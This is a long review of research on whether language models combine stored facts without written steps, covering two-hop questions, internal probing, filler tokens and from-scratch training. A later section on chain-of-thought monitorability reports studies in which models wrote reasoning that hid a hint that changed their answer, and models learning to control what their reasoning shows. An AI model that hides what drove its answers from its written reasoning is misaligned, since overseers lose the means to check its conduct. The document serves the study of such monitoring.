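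Yang and colleagues could check training data directly for OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published its data in order. They found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. At some point it also answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly, and for 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. So a model can combine facts without having seen the two ends of the chain together, though this small model rarely did.

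Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, the best of which dated from 2024. When the models had to answer immediately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 8.4% of the questions whose parts it knew, and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. GPT-4o's score rose to 92.8% when it wrote out steps first.

These averages combine very different results for different types of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% right without written steps and GPT-4o got 84.5%. When it was a year, as in the question about Taylor Swift, they got 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are low because the bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. The screening caused much of this imbalance, because people and universities often appear in print alongside facts about their countries.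 A test with a different mix of questions could have given almost any average between 6% and 84%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that countries are easier because training text more often presents facts about them together or already combined. Alternatively, a university's name may be so closely associated with its country that the question barely requires two hops. Someone's birth year is a more isolated fact. Yang and colleagues found traces of the bridge entity inside one small model more often for countries than for years, which fits either explanation.

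### Where in the network the facts meet

An immediate answer might be hard because of how a model processes a question. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. To answer a two-hop question at once, the model has to find the bridge entity and then look up a fact about it in a single pass through the layers.

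Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to find out where in the model's layers each lookup takes place. They built 82,020 unfinished sentences from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model also produced "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they removed the sentence for that model. This filter removes many sentences that a model can complete by a shortcut, but they did not search a corpus for pairs of names as Yang and colleagues later did.

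Their main tool, Patchscopes, uses the model to describe its own hidden states. The researchers copy the hidden state of the word "Imagine" at some layer. They then use it to replace a placeholder in a different prompt, where the placeholder follows short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and the model continues the text. If the continuation is about John Lennon, the state must have contained information about him, even though the original sentence never named him.

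Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity this way in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The entity usually appeared in the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the sentence. The table gives the average layer at which the entity and the answer first became readable, both for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

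| Model | Layers | Bridge entity (right / wrong) | Answer (right / wrong) | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 62% |

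Biran and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late. By the time it has identified the performer as Lennon, it may have passed the layers that store who Lennon's spouse was. The averages for Llama 3 8B fit this well, because the bridge entity appeared three layers later in the failures. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so lateness can't be the whole explanation.

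The last column comes from a more direct test, called back-patching. The researchers ran the model on the question once, copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, and let the model continue, so that some layers processed the state a second time. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which token they patched. These figures are upper bounds, because an answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some corrections may be due to chance.

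For 33% to 65% of the questions that models got wrong, Patchscopes still found the correct answer at the last token. In such a case, the model had apparently computed "Yoko Ono" at some layer but then output a different answer. So a model that can recall both facts but answers incorrectly may still have combined them.

If the layer-order account is right, it also explains why written steps help so much. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes input to the first layer, so every layer is available for the next lookup.

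In longer chains, the answer can become readable before the first bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops from a collection called MQuAKE. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order, with the bridge entity readable from layer 4.6 on average and the answer from layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable from layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity only from layer 5.6. A model that worked through the hops in order would reach the first bridge entity before the answer. The paper proposes instead that early layers retrieve many related entities at once, and that later layers select the one that fits the question. But the early answer could also come from a shortcut, in which the model goes directly from the name at the start of the question to the answer.

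Evidence suggests that models sometimes skip the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a simpler technique, the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into words as if it had come from the final layer. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite showed up clearly in the intermediate layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they saw no sign of the director. Most examples clearly fit one pattern or the other, and the pattern had little relation to the model's accuracy on a task. Skipping the bridge entity was more common in tasks where a single fixed shift in the model's internal representation led from the inputs to roughly the right answers. In those tasks, the model seems to have learned the composed relation as a single relation. The director may instead have been present in a form that the logit lens can't detect,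 although Patchscopes and an experiment that altered the hidden states gave similar results.

Finding a bridge entity doesn't prove that the model used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model retrieved the bridge entity correctly but its higher layers often didn't use it.

### Chains of unrelated facts

Screening a corpus is laborious and never conclusive. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead combined facts that nobody would have a reason to mention together. He used real facts because models seem to combine invented facts added by fine-tuning much less readily.

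His questions link one fact to the next through a number. A template starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a person died or the number of seats in a state legislature. That number then identifies something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a prize in that year of the twentieth century. Further hops lead from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from a prizewinner to a date of birth. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. A three-hop question takes Alexander Pushkin's age at death and asks for the flower of the state that joined the union in that position. Pushkin died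 at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

Each template has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%, and Greenblatt applied the same principle to the intermediate values. He also avoided overly familiar first steps. "The 17th US president" is practically a synonym for Andrew Johnson, so a question about that president's birthday has only one real hop. No template appears twice in the same question. These precautions make a corpus search hardly necessary. However, the questions are all rather similar.

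Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the questions right when it could write out its reasoning, and it got 99.7% of the single hops right. It therefore rarely failed because it didn't know the facts, and its score on immediate answers is close to one minus the compositionality gap.

The main results come from prompts with filler tokens, which are extra tokens that carry no information about the question. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler and added them after the question.

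| | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes how these results changed the view of filler tokens. An earlier study had replaced a model's written reasoning with a row of full stops and found no benefit. Another had shown that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with specially designed training. Greenblatt found that filler helped commercial models without such training, and that repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did.

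A simple version of the layer-order account doesn't easily explain why filler helps. Filler gives the model more tokens on which to compute in parallel, but it adds no layers between the question and the answer. If filler nearly doubles Gemini's score on three-hop questions, a shortage of layers can't be the only obstacle.

Other results fit the account better. In January 2023, Leo Gao, another AI researcher, predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and proposed two test questions. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler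 and 20% without. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it only had to recall two numbers and add them, and 7.3% when it also had to name the element with that atomic number. A model can look up two numbers at the same time and add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the total.

The fall in Gemini's scores also looks more like a limit on how many hops it can handle than a steady loss at each hop. If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, three-hop accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, close to the 34% that Greenblatt observed. Four-hop accuracy would then be 22%, but the observed score was near chance, though the four-hop questions may simply have involved harder facts.

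By comparison, Llama 3 8B did suspiciously well on MQuAKE. Going by the counts in *Layer-Order Inversion*, it correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions whose parts it knew, and 41% of both the three-hop and the four-hop ones. A small model from 2024 is unlikely to be able to combine four facts without written steps when Gemini 3 Pro cannot. Many of its correct answers probably came from shortcuts, which would also explain how the end of a chain could become readable before the beginning.

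The weak point in Greenblatt's results is that Gemini 3 Pro may have been reasoning. Google provides no setting to disable reasoning in that model, so he wrote the start of each reply himself, which usually made the model answer immediately. He marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service he used returning the text, and he put the chance that this had significantly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's failure on the four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that was reasoning should have been able to answer them. He also capped replies at 20 tokens, and raising the cap made little difference. The Claude scores don't depend on his workaround for Gemini.

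### Later models and better pretraining

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models in October 2026, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. The questions were chains of one to six hops built from Wikidata, 200 of each length, and each model was scored only on chains for which it knew every fact. The paper highlights results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, which correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions but no more than 12% of questions with four or more hops.

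The best of these two-hop scores is slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's in Greenblatt's test, but the questions are easier to answer by association because they involve popular entities and relations such as director, founder and father. For example, one question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and any short biography of Steven Spielberg is likely to mention both the film and the year. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two entities that aren't neighbours have a direct link in Wikidata, but many pairs that appear together in print have no such link. Their results therefore don't show that open models had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, but they do confirm that performance collapses at around four hops. When they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, the same three models answered every two-hop question correctly, so the models can evidently follow two links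 and the difficulty is in recalling them from memory.

Yang and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that adding parameters alone would do little for latent reasoning. The jump from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro shows that something has helped since, and the likeliest candidate is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of how well it does so is perplexity:

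perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without written steps. This ability is broader than combining two facts, but Greenblatt's questions are a fair example of it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this strong correlation and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures. A correlation across models can't establish causation, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have better training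 data. Even so, it suggests that latent reasoning improves as a by-product of making better models.

The amount of pretraining needed seems to be large. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of several designs, pretrained on a trillion tokens of good public text, on what may be the simplest possible two-hop puzzle. It has seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three say who was born in the same year as whom, and the last is the question. Guessing would score 33.3%. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models didn't have to remember any. They did far worse than the models that Detkov and colleagues found to be perfect at two hops from the prompt.

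OpenAI found that some architecture changes also improve reasoning without written steps, and draganover points to press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they copied a late hidden state back into an early layer. If the layer-order account is right, looping should help with exactly the questions for which a model finds the bridge entity too late.

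### What written steps prove

Written steps clearly raise scores. Yang and colleagues found almost no questions that a model got right immediately but wrong with written steps. So a model that fails when answering immediately but succeeds with written steps evidently had the facts and could apply the rule, but could not do both without writing. It is less clear whether the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

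On the earlier question about Taylor Swift, a model that writes out the chain from 1989 to Cela may have used the year it wrote down. But it may also have reached the answer Cela before writing anything and then filled in a suitable explanation, which would be easy because it has learned both facts. A grader like Drowzee's, which checks whether the listed facts are true, would give full marks in either case.

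A tester can tell these cases apart by changing "1989" to "1990" and letting the model continue. A model that relies on the written year should now answer Octavio Paz, who won in 1990. If it still answers Cela, the written year made no difference. *Reading Between the Dots* cites a similar study, in which researchers fine-tuned a small model on artificial tasks and found that the written intermediate results affected its answers. That is good evidence that written steps can affect a model's answers, but not that they always do in a large commercial model.

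Another method is to plant a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which hints changed answers and the written reasoning didn't mention them. In a two-hop question, a model could take Cela from the hint and still write out the steps from Swift to 1989 to Cela.

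Such explanations are only possible if the model can reach the answer without the steps. Some researchers therefore argue that when a model *needs* to write out the steps to reach an answer, they can be trusted to show how it got there. On Greenblatt's four-hop questions, for example, models were near chance when they had to answer immediately, while Opus 4.5 got more than 95% right with reasoning, so it must have done a large part of the work in the text.

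Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not show everything that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several degrees of necessity in experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. At three of these degrees, the written reasoning still failed to reveal what a reader needed to know. For example, a model may need to write down the year to find the prizewinner and still leave out that a hint led it to choose one candidate over another.

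Filler tokens improve answers despite being meaningless, so a higher score with more text is not enough to show that the model used what was written. But filler raised Opus 4 to only 31% on two-hop questions, whereas its successor got nearly everything right with real reasoning. Most of the benefit of written steps therefore probably comes from their content.

How much the written reasoning reveals also depends on the question. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect whether a model had relied on a hint, both when it reasoned in ordinary text and when a few hidden states replaced that text. Their success depended less on the type of reasoning than on the task and how much access they had to the model's internal states. One property of the task that mattered was how much the correct answer determines the reasoning that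 supports it. In a two-hop question about real facts, the answer determines nearly all of the reasoning, since there is usually only one bridge entity to name. A model that took a shortcut would therefore write much the same thing as one that worked through both steps.

Written reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading it can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and final answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that largely restored informative reasoning in models that had lost it, and improved it in models that hadn't. The paper treats written reasoning as something a model learns to produce because it helps with the output, so its contents depend on what the training rewards.

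Other kinds of training can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that models can get better at controlling what appears in their written reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and through training on text that other models wrote. Better pretraining also reduces the number of questions a model needs written steps to answer. GPT-4 could answer hardly any of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without written steps, so if it wrote out a correct chain of steps, it almost certainly needed them. Gemini 3 Pro can answer more than half of the questions without written steps, and for those a correct chain is much weaker evidence of how it found the answer.

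## Models trained from scratch on a known corpus

Researchers who generate a small corpus and train a new model only on it can check every sentence in the model's training data and confirm that a conclusion is absent. Even a search as thorough as Yang and colleagues' can't prove this for a commercial model.

Kassner and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret results without knowing the training corpus. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words and were already trained on ordinary text. On capital cities, 59 of 60 answers were consistent in both directions, as if the models had learned that "is the capital of" and "'s capital is" are inverses. But Google returned 54,800 hits for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta", so the models could have read both. On the relative sizes of countries, which few texts state for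 each pair, only 54 of 153 answers were consistent; in one case, Brazil came out smaller than Russia and Russia smaller than Brazil.

Further training on a known set of facts doesn't solve the problem. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained existing T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, then tested them on derived facts missing from that set. The models improved on composed facts, up to a limit, but hardly improved on inverse ones. However, the models' original training text may well have contained the composed facts, and the extra training may only have made them easier to retrieve.

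If the facts added to a model are invented, their consequences are certain to be new to it. But the model's earlier training may already have included thousands of examples of the same rule, and nobody can count them. Only training from scratch gives researchers a full record of which conclusions and examples of the rule were in the training data.

### Rules that BERT seemed to learn

For their main experiment in 2020, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT models from scratch on artificial facts, with a separate corpus for each rule. The vocabulary consisted of meaningless strings that stood for 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. Half of the relations followed the rule, and the other half appeared only in random facts.

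To produce examples of composition, the generator picks three relations r, s and t, and then repeatedly picks three entities e, f and g. Each time, it writes the premises (e, r, f) and (f, s, g) and the derived fact (e, t, g). The training set contains all the premises and 90% of the derived facts, because the model needs examples to learn that r and s together imply t. The remaining 10% form the test, in which BERT gets the subject and relation and has to predict the object.

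| Rule | Precision on training facts | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 99.97% | 98.40% |
| Equivalence | 99.95% | 98.28% |
| Inversion | 99.99% | 87.21% |
| Implication | 100.00% | 80.53% |
| Negation | 99.98% | 20.54% |
| Composition | 99.98% | 0.01% |

BERT memorised the training facts almost perfectly in every case, so it had the premises it needed. The score for composition is no better than chance, since a random choice among 5,000 entities would be right 0.02% of the time. The four rules with high scores each need only one premise.

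The high score for symmetry is misleading. Kassner and colleagues reversed random facts whose relations were not symmetric. If the training set contained (e, r, f), they gave BERT f and r and asked for the object. It answered e almost every time. BERT had learned to treat every relation as symmetric, and a model that does this will do very well on a test made only of symmetric relations.

The corpus had contained no evidence that a relation could be non-symmetric, so Kassner and colleagues added relations with clear counter-evidence, in pairs such as (e, r, f) and (f, r, g), where g is different from e. BERT memorised these facts too, but it recognised only 14.85% of the held-out ones as non-symmetric. The same problem appeared with inversion. After learning that s and t were inverses, BERT also reversed facts without changing the relation, which is like going from "Ann is a parent of Ben"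 to "Ben is a parent of Ann". When the corpus included evidence against such reversals, precision on the held-out facts fell from 87% to 17%.

A test of whether a model has learned a rule needs relations that break the rule as well as relations that follow it. Kassner and colleagues point out that most English verbs are not symmetric, so people probably assume by default that a new relation isn't symmetric, whereas BERT treated new relations as symmetric by default. They also warn that this result may not hold for much larger corpora, in which each relation appears millions of times.

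Negation was hard for BERT because it had to learn each pair of opposites separately. When Kassner and colleagues cut the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, precision rose to 91%. But BERT had learned which words were opposites without learning what "not" means. For 38% of facts about attributes with no opposite, it accepted both the statement and its denial.

To make composition easier, Kassner and colleagues put the entities into groups of ten whose members have the same relations to other groups. For example, every plane is faster than every car and every car is faster than every bike, so every plane is faster than every bike. They also added facts stating which entities belong to the same group. Precision on held-out composed facts then rose to a peak of 76%, and they concluded that BERT can learn composition if the facts have enough structure.

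A simpler explanation for the 76% is that BERT completed a pattern, possibly without any two-hop reasoning. Ten planes and ten bikes give 100 derived facts, of which about 90 go into the training set. If the test asks about one plane and one bike, the training set will typically contain the facts that this plane is faster than about nine other bikes and that all ten bikes belong together. BERT can fill the gap from these facts alone, without using the cars. It is good at this kind of inference. In a separate experiment, a single-layer version perfectly recalled facts that a whole group shared but got only about 80% of the exceptions right.

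### Composition after very long training

Four years later, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer can learn composition without groups if it trains for long enough. The study gave 2,000 invented entities 20 random facts each, 40,000 in total, and divided the facts into two sets. The training text contained every fact on its own and also combined facts from the larger set (95%) into two-hop facts. Below, a fact is "exposed" if the training text also combines it with another fact, and "isolated" if it appears only on its own.

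The model was an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. After about 14,000 training steps, it had memorised more than 99% of the training set, but its accuracy on new combinations of exposed facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on the new combinations rose to almost 100%. This kind of improvement, long after a model has memorised its training data, is called grokking.

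By contrast, accuracy on two-hop questions about isolated facts stayed at zero even after two million training steps, although the model had learned every one of those facts.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting how many facts each solution has to store. If the training set has N exposed facts and φN two-hop facts, a model that memorises everything has to store N + φN facts. A model that composes can work out the two-hop facts, but it has to store the single facts twice, in its lower layers for the first hop and in its upper layers for the second, which makes 2N at most. In the main experiment φ was 7.2, so memorising meant storing 8.2N facts. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training includes a penalty on large weights (weight decay), which gradually favours the solution that stores fewer facts. As this explanation predicts, the improvement came sooner with a stronger penalty.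 It also came sooner with a higher φ, and at φ = 18 the model got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities while keeping φ the same made no difference.

The need for two copies also explains the failure on isolated facts. If a fact never serves as a second hop in training, training doesn't lead the model to copy it into the upper layers. When a question later uses that fact as the second hop, the model finds the bridge entity but can't look up the fact about it. This fits the layer-order account of failures in larger models, in which the bridge entity becomes available only after the layers that store the next fact.

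In another experiment, the model learned attribute values such as people's ages and had to say which of two people was older. It again succeeded only after very long training, but this time it also succeeded with isolated facts. Wang and colleagues found that the model looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers, so it didn't need a second copy of each fact.

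A harder version of the experiment left some people's ages out of the training text and included only comparisons between those people and others. The test asked about two people whose ages the model had never seen. After long training, it got 99.3% right, against 33.3% for guessing, and its internal states showed that it had worked out most of the missing ages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with about 28,000 of the facts in its prompt, got 28.7% right when it answered immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning, it got only 11.3% right, mainly because it kept concluding that the answer couldn't be determined. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained at great length on this one task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model. But the result shows that a transformer can use facts in its weights to draw conclusions that are certain to be missing from its training data.

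### The cost of each extra hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the method to three and four hops. They arranged 500 invented people in five tiers of 100 and used 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", each linking a person to someone in the next tier. A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" starts in the bottom tier and moves up one tier per hop. The training set contained every individual fact and a random sample of the questions with their answers, and the test used other questions about the same people. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, from scratch.

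The table gives the smallest training set with which the model reached at least 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed in training | Share of possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tried only a few training set sizes, none below 20,000 questions, and three data points can't establish an exponential law. But the increases are large. With half the questions it needed, the model scored 4.9% on three hops and 6.3% on four. With a smaller world of 250 people and ten relations, the requirement grew fivefold for three hops and twentyfold for four.

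Four-hop questions seem to be hard to learn because the relations can be combined in so many ways. With 20 relations to choose from at each hop, there are 160,000 possible sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. It still had to combine four facts, so the length of the chain was not the main problem.

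When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues found that the model added each new hop to the lookups it had already learned.

They also looked at where each lookup happens, by replacing a hidden state with one from a question that differed in a single bridge entity. Changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later entities mattered in later layers. Yao and colleagues support this finding with a theorem about the number of layers L that a transformer needs for k hops:

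L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each stored number, d is the width of the model and H is the number of attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The proof assumes that the heads distribute their attention the same way whichever person the question is about. The bound grows in proportion to k but is too weak to matter in practice, so the evidence that longer chains need more layers comes from the experiment. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for questions with more than a million hops.

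These models did well because nearly every fact in the test questions had also appeared in training questions, and only the combinations were new. Wang and colleagues call such facts "exposed".

### People who appear only on their own

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts, and found that they go through three stages, first memorising, then answering new questions that resemble the training questions, and finally answering some that go beyond them. Success coincided with the models' hidden states forming clusters that pointed in similar directions.

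The third stage can be reconciled with the zero that Wang and colleagues found for isolated facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, cite the study on the three stages as showing that a model can use a fact for the second hop only if it has met that fact in multi-hop questions. If the lower layers hold every fact and the upper layers hold only those met in multi-hop questions, an isolated fact should work as the first hop but not as the second. Both facts were isolated in Wang and colleagues' test, so the second hop should fail.

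Karmim and colleagues tested the same limit in ordinary English sentences. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birthday, a city of birth, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a city of work, plus one friend and one enemy. Every person had a short biography, written in five different ways. Half of the people, the exposed group, also appeared in sentences that combined two facts. The other half, the isolated group, had friends and enemies only among themselves and never appeared in such sentences. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on everyone else.

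Pretrained on biographies alone, GPT-2 small answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and about 1% of two-hop questions. Larger versions, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the pretraining text. The table shows two-hop accuracy for some of these methods.

| Added to the pretraining text | Example | Exposed people | Isolated people |
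|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, also written as database entries | | 76% | 1% |

Accuracy for exposed people peaked at 76%, or 78% when the researchers repeated the experiment with a model of the same size based on the Llama design. Accuracy never rose above chance for isolated people, or for anyone on three-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if its pretraining data includes those people in combined contexts.

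The 76% may reflect recall rather than composition. The sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend states a two-hop fact that answers a question about where his friend was born. The researchers kept the test people's questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't appear to have kept the corresponding sentences out of pretraining. The sentences that omit the bridge added about 70 million tokens, or roughly 87 for each of the 800,000 two-hop facts about exposed people. That is enough to state each fact several times. The results in the table also look like recall, since sentences that name the bridge didn't help on their own, and accuracy rose only when the pretraining text included sentences worded much like the questions.

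The paper also reports that, with the best mixture, the model named a test person's friend correctly only 60% of the time but answered 76% of the two-hop questions correctly. This too suggests that the model didn't always have to find the friend first, because a model that did shouldn't do better on the two-hop questions than on naming the friend. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the 60% seems inconsistent with the paper's overall score of 99% for single facts. The two figures may come from different runs.

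The failure on isolated people is better evidence. Under the best mixture, the model answered 82% of single-fact questions about them correctly, so missing knowledge can't account for a two-hop score of 1%. But the experiment used small models, only two relations that link people, and a fixed share of combined text. Because isolated people had only isolated friends, it also can't show which part of the chain needs exposure. Asking about an isolated person with an exposed friend would help settle this, and if Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, the model should answer correctly.

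### Training on every token

Wang and colleagues graded their model only on the last word of each fact. Real language models learn by predicting every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked whether this difference changes the result.

The training set described two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. It contained all 10,000 facts on their own, plus 10,000 two-hop sentences that combined facts from the first world only. A standard eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the second world correctly, whether it learned from every token or only from the answers.

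To study how the ability might be lost, Zhang and Chen needed a model that had it, so they designed Baton, a looped transformer that runs the same layers twice. After the first pass, Baton converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the form that entity would have as an input word, and the second pass starts from there. Since both passes use the same weights, the model doesn't need a second copy of each fact. When it learned only from the answers, the most stable version reached about 99% accuracy on isolated facts and stayed there. When it learned from every token, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, with final results between 14% and 86% across six runs.

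One possible cause is that many tokens are unpredictable. After "the mother of Ann's", the next word could be any relation her mother has, such as "birthplace" or "employer". The training set contains only some of these continuations, so the model can improve its predictions by memorising which ones occur. It can also learn that descriptions of people in the second world never continue into a second hop, a pattern that holds in the training set but gives no information about the people.

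Zhang and Chen tested this explanation by changing what the model had to predict at the unpredictable positions. In one version, it learned the frequencies of the possible next words in the training set instead of one sampled word at a time. Final accuracy rose from 49% to 73%. In another, it learned probabilities that treated all entities alike, which removed any reward for memorising the quirks of the training set. Accuracy still fell from a high peak, ending at 58%. So unpredictable tokens account for only part of the loss of accuracy.

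The decline disappeared when Zhang and Chen kept those even-handed probabilities but, in two-hop sentences, trained the model to predict only the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 99% or higher. Predicting the other words in two-hop sentences must therefore cause the decline, but they don't know how. They do know that the errors arise in the second hop. Late in training, the model still answered every single-fact question about the second world correctly and usually still found the right bridge entity.

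This doesn't conflict with Yao and colleagues' good results, even though their models also learned from every token. Their test used exposed facts, and the late damage in Zhang and Chen's experiments affected only questions about isolated facts. The decline might also depend on how rare two-hop sentences are. The first world had only two for each fact, compared with about seven in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. In another 2026 study, cited by Zhang and Chen, an ordinary looped transformer trained only on answers could combine isolated facts when there were about seven two-hop facts for each single one.

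### From small models to frontier models

These corpora are all artificial. *Physics of Language Models* also trained models from scratch, but on public web text. A single run of an eight-billion-parameter model cost roughly $100,000. The paper's two-hop puzzle about birth years used random names and years and put the premises in the prompt, so the models couldn't have recalled the answers.

The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They would get this score if they worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest at random, or if they ruled out one of the three years each time and guessed between the other two. When a similar passage stated the person's birth year directly, every model got at least 99% right, so they could find information in the prompt but had difficulty following the link from one person to another. The paper reports that using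 other attributes, such as cities and colleges, or rewording the question made no difference.

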